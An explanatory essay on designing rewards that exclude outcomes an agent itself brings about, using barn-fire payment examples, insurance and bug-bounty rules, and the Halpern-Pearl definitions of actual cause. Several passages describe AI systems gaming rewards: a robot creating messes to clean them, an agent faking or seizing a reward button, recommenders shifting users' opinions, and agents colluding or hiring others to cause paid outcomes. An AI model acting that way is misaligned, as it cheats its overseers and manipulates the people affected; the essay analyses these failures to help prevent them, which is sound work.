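# Can a reward exclude outcomes the agent itself brought about?

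## Why paying for an outcome gives a reason to cause it

A conditional reward is a payment that one party promises another if a particular event occurs. Examples include fire insurance, bounties, bets, sales bonuses and the numerical scores that engineers use to train AI systems. These rewards cause little trouble when the recipient cannot influence the event. When the recipient can, the promise also gives them a reason to make the event happen, which the payer rarely wants. An insurer that covers fires, for example, does not want more of them. Insurers, economists and AI researchers have all had to ask whether a reward can cover an event but exclude the cases the recipient brought about.

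The *agent* is the person, firm or AI system that chooses the actions and receives the reward. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed, for instance "clear the dry brush if the forecast is hot, otherwise stay home". To judge whether the agent made a difference, we compare what it did with a *baseline*, the action or policy it might have followed instead. Often the baseline is to do nothing. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened in this same case under the baseline.

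The counterfactual depends on what "in this same case" means. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), a mathematical study of what reward-maximising agents have reason to influence, uses a standard method to make the phrase exact. A model of the situation consists of mechanisms, which specify how one thing depends on another, and background factors, which the model leaves to chance. To find the counterfactual, one overrides the agent's action, keeps all the other mechanisms, and holds the background factors at their actual values. For example, the weather is the same and the wire is just as faulty, and only the agent's action and its consequences differ.

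Saying that an agent caused an outcome requires a baseline to compare its action against. Holland (1986) points out in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that "A causes B" almost always means that A causes B relative to some alternative that includes not doing A. Lawyers make the same comparison with the *but-for test*, under which the agent caused an event if the event would not have happened without its action. The test has some well-known hard cases, such as two fires that would each have burned the house down on their own.

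Some firefighters earn more when there are more fires, and some have set fires partly for that reason. In 2016 a federal judge in Sacramento sentenced a former seasonal firefighter to five years in prison for arson. He had admitted to setting at least 30 wildland fires over two summers, and the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Firefighter Sentenced to Five Years in Prison for Wildland Arson* (2016) gives his reasons as boredom, overtime pay for fighting the fires, and a wish to impress his peers. Another former firefighter lit one of two fires that merged into a 469,000-acre wildfire, then Arizona's largest. He told authorities he was trying to make work for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Firefighter Sentenced in State's Largest Blaze*.

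The Tennessee Bureau of Investigation's *TBI Investigation Leads to Arrests of Firefighters and Fire Chief* (2025) announced charges against the fire chief and two firefighters in Ramer, Tennessee. Court affidavits, summarised in WBBJ's *Affidavits reveal details following arrest of local firefighters, chief*, allege that the chief had employees set fields alight to raise the department's call volume and so obtain a grant. They also allege that the fires were inside the city limits so that Ramer's own department would get the call. These are accusations made at the start of a case. Three cases also can't establish how common the practice is, and in California pay was one motive among several. But in each case the money depends on the number of fires, regardless of how they started.

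### Causing, faking and letting happen

A payer might want to exclude more than arson. An agent can *cause* the event, as an arsonist does. It can *fake* the record of the event, which changes only what the payer sees. It can also *let the event happen*, for example by noticing a small fire that it could put out with a bucket of water and leaving it alone because the fire is worth money.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early research agenda for the field, uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate both causing and faking an outcome. If the robot is rewarded for cleaning up messes, it may create messes in order to clean them. If it is rewarded for not seeing any messes, it "might simply close its eyes". Both strategies leave the office dirtier than it should be, but better cameras would defeat only the second. The robot that makes messes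 really does clean them up, and even a perfect camera in every room would confirm that.

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, takes the faking problem further. Suppose the designers want an apricot on a plate, and a human observer presses a reward button when they see one there. An agent of modest abilities can get the button pressed only by fetching an apricot. A more capable agent could fool the observer with an easily made fake, take over the button, or tamper with the connection between the button and its own inputs. The reward was attached to a signal all along, and the signal tracked apricots only while the agent couldn't produce it without one. Hanoi's colonial government took a similar risk in 1902 when it paid one cent for each rat's tail as evidence of a dead rat, because people could cut the tails off live rats.

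Preventing the agent from faking the event requires a record that the agent cannot alter, which no clause about causes can provide. We therefore assume for now that the payer always sees correctly whether the event occurred. The agent could still cause the event or let it happen, and a small example shows the difference.

### Three payment rules for one fire

An agent looks after a barn for a season. A fire starts by itself with probability 0.1, and the payment at stake is 10. The agent can start a fire at a cost to itself of 1, prevent any fire at a cost of 0.5, or wait at no cost. Waiting is the baseline.

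Write F(a) for the fire under the action the agent actually takes: F(a) is 1 if there is a fire and 0 if there is none. Write F(b) for the same thing under the baseline. The payer can then choose among three rules:

- **Pay on the event**: pay whenever the fire occurs. The payment is 10 × F(a).
- **Pay unless caused**: pay when the fire occurs and would have occurred under the baseline too. The payment is 10 × F(a) × F(b).
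- **Pay on the baseline**: pay when the fire would have occurred under the baseline, whatever in fact happened. The payment is 10 × F(b).

The agent's expected gain, after costs, comes out as follows.

| Rule | Start a fire | Wait | Prevent a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on the event | 9 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Pay unless caused | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Pay on the baseline | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under pay on the event, an agent that starts a fire spends 1 and is certain to collect 10, for a net gain of 9. An agent that waits is paid one time in ten, for an average gain of 1, so arson is better by 8. With a payment of P, starting a fire yields P − 1 and waiting yields 0.1 × P, so arson is the better choice whenever P exceeds about 1.11. The incentive is stronger when fires are rare, because an agent that waits is paid less often. If fires started by themselves nine times in ten, arson would not be worth its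 cost until the payment passed 10.

Pay unless caused takes that gain away. An agent that starts a fire still has to pay the cost of 1, and it collects only in the one season in ten when a fire was coming anyway, so it expects 0. The result does not depend on these particular numbers. A payment requires F(b) to be 1, and an agent that follows the baseline already collects in every such case, so no other action can bring in more. (The rule does have the odd feature that an arsonist gets paid if lightning was about to strike the same barn.)

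The rule doesn't remove the agent's reason to let a fire burn. Suppose the agent could prevent the fire effortlessly, by closing a door. Preventing the fire yields 0 and waiting yields 1, so the agent leaves the door open. Relative to a baseline of doing nothing, the agent hasn't caused the fire, so the clause that excludes arson doesn't apply. A payer could try a stricter baseline, such as "prevent every fire", under which letting the barn burn would count as causing the fire. But no fire ever occurs under that baseline, so F(b) is always 0 and the agent never gets paid.

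Paying on the baseline removes both motives. The agent's expected payment is 1 whatever it does, so the values in the bottom row of the table differ only by the costs of the actions. Waiting still beats preventing, by 1 to 0.5, because prevention costs 0.5. If prevention were free, the two would be equal, and any dislike of fires, however slight, would make the agent close the door.

Suppose the agent loses L if the barn burns. With no payment on offer, it will prevent fires when the expected loss of 0.1 × L is more than the cost of 0.5, so when L is above 5. The threshold stays at 5 under pay on the baseline. It rises to 15 under pay unless caused, because each fire the agent prevents also costs it a payment of 10. The threshold is also 15 under pay on the event, but there an agent with L below about 8.9 does better still by lighting the fire itself. So an agent that stands to lose 8 would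 burn the barn under pay on the event, neither burn nor protect it under pay unless caused, and protect it under pay on the baseline, as it would with no payment.

### A payment that does not depend on the action

That last comparison also shows the weakness of pay on the baseline. The expression 10 × F(b) does not contain the agent's action, so the payment is the same whether the agent burns the barn, guards it or does nothing. It therefore gives the agent no reason to do any of these. A payer who knew that the probability was 0.1 could pay 1 at the start of the season and give the agent exactly the same incentives. The rule is useless to an employer who wants the agent to fight fires, or to a bounty office that wants it to find something.

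*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), a paper on agents that learn what their reward is as they act, illustrates the contrast with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence what the envelope contains. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write that reward itself. The contents of the old envelope are safe as a condition for payment because the agent can't change them, and for the same reason it has no incentive to try, so they matter only through how the agent acts in response to them.

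In the barn example, too, paying on the baseline becomes useful when the agent has a second choice that should depend on the risk of fire. Suppose the agent can fill a water tank at a cost of 0.4, and is promised 10 if the tank is full and a fire would have started by itself. In an ordinary season, when the chance of fire is 0.1, filling the tank is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the agent fills it. In a wet season, when the chance is only 0.01, filling it is worth 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the agent leaves it empty. The agent therefore fills the tank only when the risk of fire justifies the cost, and it has no reason to light a fire, which would only add a cost of 1. If the payer instead promised the 10 for a full tank and an actual fire, the agent's best plan would be to fill the tank and then light the barn, for 10 − 0.4 − 1 = 8.6.

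*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example with this structure, in which a robot at a concert hands out wristbands to adults at the door and later serves alcohol at the bar. Its reward at the bar depends, as it should, on whether the customer has a wristband. But the robot also controls the wristbands, so it gives one to everybody to sell more drinks. One remedy in the paper is to reward the robot for serving customers who *would have had* a wristband if it had checked every customer's ID. The paper proves that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks to exactly the people it believes to be adults. Its choice at the bar still depends on the customer's age, which it can estimate but cannot change.

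They also acknowledge a drawback. Because the reward no longer depends on the actual wristband, the staff could not use wristbands to control the robot, say by cutting one off a customer who had drunk enough.

### The fact nobody observes

Both "pay unless caused" and "pay on the baseline" contain F(b), which a payer can generally observe only if the agent waited. If the agent did anything else, F(b) describes a season that never took place. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference", meaning that nobody can observe the results of both a treatment and its alternative on the same unit. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. A test at the end of the year shows how the child did, but there is no score for the same child after that year on the standard programme.

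Holland thought causal knowledge was still possible despite the problem, and there are two ways to get it. One is to assume that things are stable. Anyone who flicks a light switch feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, and is usually right, but that confidence would be misplaced if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. The assumption is similarly unreliable for a barn that sometimes catches fire by itself. The other way is to compare averages over many cases, some with the treatment and some without. This can show that barns burn more often once their owners have insurance, but it can't show whether a particular barn would have burned anyway, which a payer deciding a single claim needs to know.

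A designer can sometimes make the baseline happen. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers an AI system that only answers questions, but whose answers might influence what it predicts. If the system has no stake in its answers, it has no reason to manipulate anyone, but also no reason to be accurate, and the paper calls such a design "totally useless". The proposed fix is to hide the answer from everyone on a small, random share of occasions, have an automatic process check it against what happens, and reward the system only on those occasions. The baseline is a world in which nobody reads the answer, and on those occasions it actually occurs. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that what happens when people do read the answer then has no effect on the reward, so the system gains nothing from a self-fulfilling prophecy. Insurers cannot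 do the same, because they cannot observe what would have happened without the policyholder's influence.

Even the baseline can be hard to define. Amodei and colleagues considered comparing a robot's effects with those of a robot that stands still, but noted that if the robot is carrying a heavy box, "suddenly ceasing your course of action may be anything but passive."

Payers in everyday life mostly rely on facts they can check in place of the counterfactual, which they can't check. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, pays people who report security flaws in its software. A programmer could plant a flaw and then report it, so Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* requires that the claimant did not write the faulty code or otherwise take part in contributing it. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program FAQ* extends the exclusion to the code's reviewers, who might have let a flaw through. Mozilla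 can apply these rules using the project's records of who wrote and reviewed the code, without working out whether the flaw would have existed without the claimant. But the rules also exclude an honest author who finds an old mistake of her own, and they don't stop an author from tipping off a friend.

The same programme contains a second counterfactual, and here Mozilla wants the claimant to have made a difference. It aims to pay for flaws that it would not have found and fixed without the report. For its client applications, it therefore allows seven days for its own automated tools to find the same flaw before it decides whether to pay.

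Carbon credits show what can happen when the stand-in for what would have happened without the reward is missing or weak. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that several Russian chemical plants raised their output of potent greenhouse-gas waste to "unprecedented levels" once they could earn credits by destroying it. The plants really did destroy the waste. But to pay only for waste that a plant would have produced anyway, the scheme needed to know how much the plant would have produced without credits. Output from the years before the scheme is an obvious substitute, and the plant can't change it afterward, though a plant that expected the scheme could have raised its output in advance.

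### Judging afterwards or removing the motive beforehand

Payers who cannot observe the counterfactual have taken two approaches. One is to judge the cause afterwards. An insurer promises to pay for a loss, investigates suspicious claims, and refuses to pay if it can prove that the claimant caused the loss. This is "pay unless caused" with a human investigation in place of F(b), and it deters arson only to the extent that claimants expect the investigation to succeed. It also leaves the insurer with the wider problem of *moral hazard*, the change in people's behaviour when they are covered against a loss, which includes carelessness, such as leaving a door open, as well as arson.

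The other approach is to remove the motive beforehand, by writing the reward so that the agent gains nothing from influencing the event. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed this idea, under the name "variable indifference", among preliminary approaches to keeping an agent from gaming its reward. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Such a system can gain by changing its users' opinions, because users with stronger emotions may click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences, rather than for actual clicks. The system then still has a reason to offer posts the user would like but gains nothing from changing the user's opinions, so nobody has to determine afterwards whether it did. The design depends on predicting the clicks of the user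 as they were before the posts had any effect, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. If the model's predictions reflected the effects of earlier posts, the system would again have a motive to change the user's opinions.

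## What counts as having brought an outcome about

Anyone who judges afterwards whether an agent caused a loss has to define "caused." "Pay unless caused" uses the but-for test, which gives the right answer when a lone arsonist sets a fire that nothing else would have started. The test is less reliable when something else would have started the fire anyway.

### Four awkward fires

Suppose the agent drops a match in the hay just as lightning hits the roof, and either would have burned the barn on its own. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. The barn would have burned without the match, so F(b) is 1 and the agent collects 10. If the hay is instead damp and burns only when the match and lightning come together, F(b) is 0 and the agent collects nothing, although it did the same thing.

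A lone agent still gains nothing from arson, but two agents can profit by colluding. Suppose each is promised 10 if the same barn burns, and both drop matches. The barn would have burned without either one's match, so neither agent made a difference. Both therefore collect, and each has 9 after costs. If both had waited, each would have expected 1. Neither gains by deciding independently to light a match. If the other waits, lighting yields 0 and waiting yields 1. If the other lights, lighting yields 9 and waiting yields 10. But two agents who trust each other can agree that both will light, which raises their joint takings from 2 to 18.

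In the second case, the agent burns the barn at noon, and lightning strikes at midnight that would have burned it if the agent had not. This is *preemption*, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes as two routes to an outcome, each perhaps sufficient, where one operates and stops the other from operating. Most people would say that the agent burned the barn. The agent's payoff depends on how the contract describes the event. If the event is "the barn burns this season", F(b) is 1 and the agent gets 10. If it is "the barn burns at noon", F(b) is 0 and the agent gets nothing.

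*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses a similar case without an arsonist. Heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and it burns in June instead. It would be strange to say that the rain caused the fire, but reasonable to say that it caused a June fire as opposed to a May one. The paper distinguishes the two claims by giving the fire variable three values: no fire, a fire in May and a fire in June. A contract could make the same distinction by specifying the time of the fire. The noon arsonist would then be denied the reward, but so would an honest agent whose repairs had delayed a fire by an hour.

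The third case is an *omission*, in which the agent sees straw smouldering and walks on. As with the open door, it collects 10 if the baseline is waiting and never collects if it is "prevent every fire". A workable baseline between these is "put out the fires you can". Suppose the agent could stop six in ten of the fires that start by themselves. F(b) is then 1 only for the other four, so the agent expects 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 whether it puts out the six or lets them burn. It no longer has a reason to walk past the straw, but the payer has to know which fires the agent could have stopped.

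"Could have" is also ambiguous. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) imagine Bob in a room with a ticking bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse. He runs away and it explodes. He could have typed the right code, but unless he knew it, he would almost certainly have typed a wrong one. Halpern and Pass prefer to judge by what he would have entered if he had stayed, so running away is a cause of the explosion only if he knew the code. If the code had a single digit, they think running away would arguably be a cause whether or not he knew it.

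In the fourth case, the agent only makes a fire more likely. It stores oily rags in the loft, which raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, and the barn burns. If the rags never prevent a fire, then a third of the fires in barns with rags would have happened anyway. Under Pay unless caused, the agent gets 10 for each of these fires and nothing for the rest, so it expects 1, the same as from waiting. But nobody can tell which fires these are. An investigator can at best estimate the chance that a given fire would not have happened without the rags, which statisticians call the *probability of necessity*.

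A payer who knew both probabilities could avoid the question by paying a third of the sum, 3.33, for every fire. The agent's expected payment would still be 0.3 × 3.33 = 1. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also treats blame as a matter of degree, measuring it by how much an action changes the probability of an unwanted outcome compared with an alternative action.

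This calculation assumes that background factors settle what would have happened without the rags. If fires are partly a matter of pure chance, there may be no such fact. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, responds by requiring only that the outcome *might* have been different. The rags then count as a cause of every fire that follows them, and the agent never collects. But this condition is so easy to meet that if the agent had fitted a fire door that lowered the risk without removing it, the door would count as a cause too, because the barn might have survived without it.

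### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the idea behind the but-for test but applied it while holding some other facts fixed. Their definition of an *actual cause*, meaning the cause of a particular event, is the most influential in the field. It has three versions, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares them on a long list of examples.

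The definition always applies to a causal model, here written as variables and equations. For the first fire, M is 1 if the agent drops the match, L is 1 if lightning strikes, and F = max(M, L), so there is a fire if either happens. In the actual case M and L are both 1. An event, or a combination of events, is an actual cause of the fire if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: the event and the fire both happened.
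- AC2: for some permitted way of fixing other variables, the fire would not have happened if the event had been different.
- AC3: the cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping it and sneezing.

The versions differ in what AC2 permits. The 2001 version lets one set other variables to values they never had, subject to a check. The fire must happen when one restores the event and keeps those variables at their new values, even if one also returns any of the remaining variables to their actual values. The 2005 version extends the check to cases where one gives only some of the changed variables their new values.

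A story about a prisoner prompted that change. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner with C's own gun. Under the 2001 version, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because that version allows one to suppose that B shot and C didn't. Under the 2005 version it isn't a cause, because if C hadn't shot and B still hadn't either, the prisoner would have lived even though A loaded the gun.

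The 2015 version is simpler. One may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had, and the extra check becomes unnecessary.

When both the match and the lightning are present, the match meets all three conditions of the 2001 version. AC1 holds because M and F are both 1. AC2 holds because, with L set to 0, F = max(0, 0) = 0 without the match and F = max(1, 0) = 1 with it. AC3 holds because a single event has no parts to drop. The 2005 version also requires that F remain 1 when L returns to its actual value, which it does because max(1, 1) = 1. So the match is a cause of the fire under both versions, and by the same steps so is the lightning.

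In the 2015 version, L has to stay at 1. Removing the match gives max(0, 1) = 1, so the barn still burns and the match fails AC2. The lightning fails for the same reason. Together they satisfy AC2, because setting both to 0 gives max(0, 0) = 0, and they satisfy AC3 because neither satisfies AC2 alone. The cause is therefore the match and the lightning together, and Halpern calls the match alone only *part* of a cause.

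The wording of a contract would have to account for this. If the agent is paid "unless the agent's act was a cause", the arsonist gets nothing under the first two versions but is paid under the third. Changing the condition to "unless the agent's act was part of a cause" rules out payment under all three. It also rules out payment to the two agents who made a pact, since their two matches are jointly the cause.

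The noon fire needs a richer model, because F = max(M, L) doesn't represent which fire came first. Let N be 1 if the noon fire burns the barn, and K be 1 if the lightning burns a barn that is still standing. Then N = M, K is 1 exactly when L is 1 and N is 0, and F = max(N, K). In the actual case the barn had already burned down by midnight, so K is 0. If we hold K at 0 and remove the match, N becomes 0 and so does F, which makes the match a cause. The lightning isn't a cause, because holding variables at their actual values never makes the fire depend on it.

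*Causes and Explanations*, which set out the 2005 version, motivates holding K fixed with an example of two fires heading for a house. If fire A arrives first, whether the house burns depends on A when we imagine firefighters turning up after A arrives and before B does. Holding K fixed is meant to allow only imagined changes that don't interfere with the processes actually at work.

The match comes out as follows:

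| Fire | But-for test | 2001 and 2005 versions | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either match or lightning is enough | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Match and lightning are both needed | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Match at noon, lightning at midnight | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |

### Objections to the definition

Some critics think the 2015 version has the first two rows the wrong way round. It counts each event as a cause when the fire needs both, and the pair as the cause when either event would be enough. *What caused what?* (2017) argues that these verdicts should be swapped. Halpern considers it an advantage that his version distinguishes the two fires at all.

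A more practical worry for a payer is that the verdict depends on how the model is written. If we add a variable B for "match but no lightning" and write F = max(L, B), every combination of match and lightning gives the same result as before. But now, if we hold B at its actual value of 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so all three versions count the lightning as a cause on its own and the match as not even part of one. With separate variables for "match only", "lightning only" and "both", the match becomes a full cause even under the 2015 version. Halpern thinks the verdict should depend on the choice of variables, because that choice reflects what the modeller cares about. In a dispute over money, though, the claimant would argue for the model with B. The insurer might prefer to leave out lightning, because a factor with no variable in the model cannot count as a cause, as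 *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) points out.

The older versions have a different problem, which Halpern illustrates with two companies that poison a river. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. B made no difference, and under the 2015 version it is not a cause. Under the older versions, whether B is a cause depends on how much A could have dumped. B is a cause if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 100 or nothing.

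All three versions give a counterintuitive answer in one of Halpern's examples. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then poisons the coffee to make the bodyguard look good, which he would not have done without the antidote. The man survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, he dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival, and a bodyguard paid per life saved would be paid for this one. Halpern's remedy is to disregard imagined situations that are less normal than the real one, such as this assassin poisoning coffee that contains no antidote. The antidote then no longer counts as a cause, which matches intuition, but somebody has to judge what is normal.

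Halpern doesn't claim that his definition is the right one, and says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is. Ten years later, he and Pass restated the idea without equations. In their version, A is a cause of B if, given some other true fact, B would not have happened without A. What counts as a cause then depends heavily on which facts one may use. If they include arbitrary "either this or that" statements, anything can count as a cause of the fire.

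Beckers objects to testing definitions against intuitions about examples. He starts from the use of causal statements in learning and communicating how a system works, and reaches a definition that gives almost the same verdicts as his earlier one. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reviews four prominent versions of AC2 and reports that the cycle of proposals and counterexamples continues. Some authors it cites have stopped looking for a single definition and accept several.

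These disputes matter little for a lone agent that cares only about the payment, because the but-for test already removes any gain from arson. They matter when agents can make pacts, or when an agent has a reason besides the payment to do something that burns the barn.

### Training an agent not to be the cause

In *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, Herlau (2022) built a learning system around an agent with such a reason. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and settles on a policy that earns more. Herlau's agent is camping in a dry forest. Camping at a safe site is worth 10. Camping at an unsafe site, which is easier to reach, is worth 20 but burns down the forest. If the forest burns down, the reward drops by 100. A pyromaniac is also on the loose and will burn it down whatever the agent does. The totals are −100 for not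 camping, −90 for camping safely and −80 for camping unsafely, so an ordinary learner chooses the unsafe site and burns down the forest.

A but-for penalty wouldn't change that, because the forest burns under every policy and the agent never makes the difference. The unsafe site is still worth 10 more. Herlau instead uses the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. The designer supplies a causal model of the fire and specifies how events in the simulation set its variables. Whenever the forest burns, the program works out all the actual causes, which may include the unsafe campfire, the pyromaniac or both. It then estimates how far the agent is to blame for each cause and multiplies the penalty of 100 by the highest estimate.

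The agent's blame for a cause is 1 − T/T⁺, where T is the expected number of steps until the cause occurs, given what the agent did, and T⁺ is the longest the agent could have expected to delay it. If the agent could have delayed the cause for 20 steps but its action brings the cause about in 1, the blame is 0.95. Herlau uses times because probabilities are misleading in this problem. When the agent burns the forest early, the episode ends before the pyromaniac acts, so the probabilities make it look as if the agent could control him. T⁺ also records past delays, so an agent remains to blame for an earlier reckless act even if it behaves perfectly afterwards, unless it gets back to a safe position.

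Herlau trained 50 copies of each learner and tested each copy on 100 episodes. The ordinary learner averaged −80.000 and the causal learner −90.008, which means the causal learner camped safely. When actions sometimes failed, the averages were −82.286 and −90.640. The difference comes from the causal learner's blame estimates, which were 0.989 for an unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac in the first setting, and 0.741 and 0.016 in the second.

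So the method works on a problem with one decision that matters and a causal model the designer wrote by hand. It is less clear what the constraint achieved, since the forest burned anyway and the agent gave up 10 to have no part in it. Giving up that much is worthwhile if the designer cares who burned the forest, or isn't sure the pyromaniac will come.

Later work addresses some of the method's limits. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) tries to infer actual causes from data. It suggests that an undesirable cause such as "I caused injury to this person" could then be found and checked, but notes that earlier methods would struggle with the amount of data an agent processes. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) covers agents that avoid a rule by bringing about an exception to it. Its method separates exceptions with outside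 causes from those the agent is responsible for, the same distinction a payer wants to make between fires.

Other researchers compare the chosen action with an alternative instead of identifying actual causes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the share of individuals who do worse under the chosen action than they would have under another. This share can be large even when the chosen action is better on average. Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, train simulated cars to merge onto a motorway, and hold each car responsible for the extra risk of very bad outcomes it adds compared with a safe reference policy. In dense traffic, their system raised the success rate by 66% and cut the crash rate by 56% compared with the best competing method on each measure. The system has several other new components, so these gains can't be attributed to the responsibility measure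 alone.

### Fires that other people light

Herlau's formula compares the agent with one that delays the event as long as possible. The camper in his example gets almost no blame for the pyromaniac's fire because it can't do anything about him. If it could have tied him to a tree, leaving him free would have made the fire start sooner, and the camper would have got the blame.

An agent can contribute to a barn fire directly or through other people. It might light the barn itself, or deliberately talk a neighbour into lighting it. It might provoke the neighbour with a careless remark when it could have predicted the result, or set off a longer chain of events that ends with the neighbour deciding to light the barn. Or it might take a different road one morning and start a run of accidents, which nobody could have foreseen, that ends in a fire. All five are alike when compared with doing nothing,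 because there would have been no fire without the agent's act. We see the later cases as somebody else's doing partly because we can't predict them, and an agent that could foresee everything wouldn't have that excuse.

Suppose the agent pays a penalty for every fire of these five kinds. Almost anything it does will alter what its neighbours do later, so it gains by keeping them from doing very much. AI safety researchers call such an agent *clingy*. (A clause that only withholds a payment is milder. If the neighbour's fire traces back to the agent, the agent gets nothing, but it would also have got nothing without a fire, so it has no reason to lock him up.)

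Removing the agent's choices while keeping the neighbour's fixed fails to separate their contributions. Suppose a robot pushes a vase to the left, and a person who could not reach it before then decides to break it. If the person made the same movements but the robot stood still, the vase would remain out of reach and survive. The comparison would therefore attribute the result of the person's decision to the robot.

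A step-by-step comparison works better. At each step, we compare the robot's next move with stopping now, and take whatever people have done so far as given. At the first step, the push puts the vase in a new place, and the robot is responsible for that. At the second step, the vase is within the person's reach even if the robot stops, so the person breaks it either way and the robot isn't responsible for the breakage. The comparison also needs to count only damage that actually occurs, because if the robot pushes a vase off a table and catches it, stopping halfway would have broken it.

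*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a stepwise baseline in training for related reasons. Comparing the world with its starting state would penalise the agent for changes it did not cause. Comparing the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step avoids counting any act twice and gives inaction no penalty.

Suppose the agent leaves a lit candle in a barn, and it will burn down to the straw in an hour. From the next step onward, the barn will burn whether or not the agent does anything more, so a comparison of immediate changes never attributes the fire to the agent. Following each step's consequences to the end would attribute the fire to it. But that would also count whatever a neighbour does because the agent provoked him, unless the comparison assumes he acts as if he had heard nothing. To count the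 fire but not the neighbour's actions, the designer has to decide that other people's choices interrupt the agent's responsibility and that physical processes like a burning candle don't.

If the clause ignores what other people choose to do, an agent can collect the reward by getting someone else to cause the outcome. Suppose the neighbour will burn the barn for a fee of 3. The agent pays 3, collects 10 and keeps 7, whereas waiting would have brought it 1. It will hire him at any price below 9. Threats and persuasion would also work, and may be cheaper. If the clause instead attributes to the agent everything that follows from its actions, hiring him yields 1 − 3 = −2, but the agent who made a careless remark loses its claim too.

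There seems to be a trade-off in how far a rule holds the agent responsible for what other people do. Excusing the agent for more of their actions means relying more on it not to manipulate them, while holding a penalised agent responsible for more of their actions gives it more reason to restrain them. Some dispute this because restraining people is itself a large effect on the world, so an agent that answers for everything downstream might prefer to leave them alone. But such an agent may undo its own good work. If it saves a barn that would have burned without it, burning the barn afterwards brings the world back into line with the baseline.

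Most people would treat the agent who hires the neighbour differently from the agent who makes a careless remark because of what each was trying to do. Formal definitions of intention are meant to capture this difference, and insurance law has tests for losses that a claimant brings about through someone else. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance for the AI model Claude that leaves the matter to judgment. Under that guidance, Claude should weigh how likely and how severe a harm is, its own counterfactual impact, and whether it is the proximate cause, and being a distant cause of harm is still "not good".

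Another possibility is to divide the responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) does this with the Shapley value, a standard method for sharing out a joint result according to what each participant adds. In its example, two cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If both had braked, the first would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, giving a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 chance of a crash.

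The first car's refusal to brake raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second car brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it doesn't. The first car's share is 0.64, the average of those two increases (0.48 and 0.8). The second car's refusal adds 0.08 if the first car brakes and 0.4 if it doesn't, so its share is 0.24. The first car bears more because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided.

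Their method handles the two arsonists well, giving each a share of 0.45 for a fire that the but-for test would attribute to neither. But it can divide blame fairly and still leave arson profitable. The agent that hires a neighbour also gets a share of 0.45, because setting the fire takes both of them and it had a 0.1 chance of starting anyway. If the payer withholds 45% of the payment, the agent collects 5.5, pays the neighbour 3 and keeps 2.5, which is still more than it would expect to get by waiting.

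### Who chooses the baseline

Suppose a night watchman and a passing neighbour both see straw smouldering and walk on, and a fire follows. Most people would compare what happened with what would have happened if the watchman had done his job, or if the neighbour had never been there. By those comparisons, the watchman's omission caused the fire and the neighbour's didn't, though they did the same thing. The comparisons differ because the two had different duties to the owner, and those duties have to be specified from outside the causal model.

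Researchers who define harm have run into the same difficulty. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) requires the user to supply the default action, warns that it should not always be "do nothing", and offers no general method for choosing it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of well-being and describes choosing that level as complicated. The choice can reverse a ranking. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. They would drop the counterfactual comparison and rank treatments by expected utility.

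There is still a reasonable case that "do nothing" is a neutral baseline. What would happen if a machine stayed switched off is a factual question, and people who disagree about everything the machine ought to do could agree on the answer. A designer can sometimes produce that situation, as with the question-answering system whose answers stay hidden on random occasions. To take away the gain from arson, a payer also needs only a baseline that the agent can't alter and that doesn't itself involve burning barns. Inaction meets both requirements, so the payer doesn't need a theory of what people owe each other.

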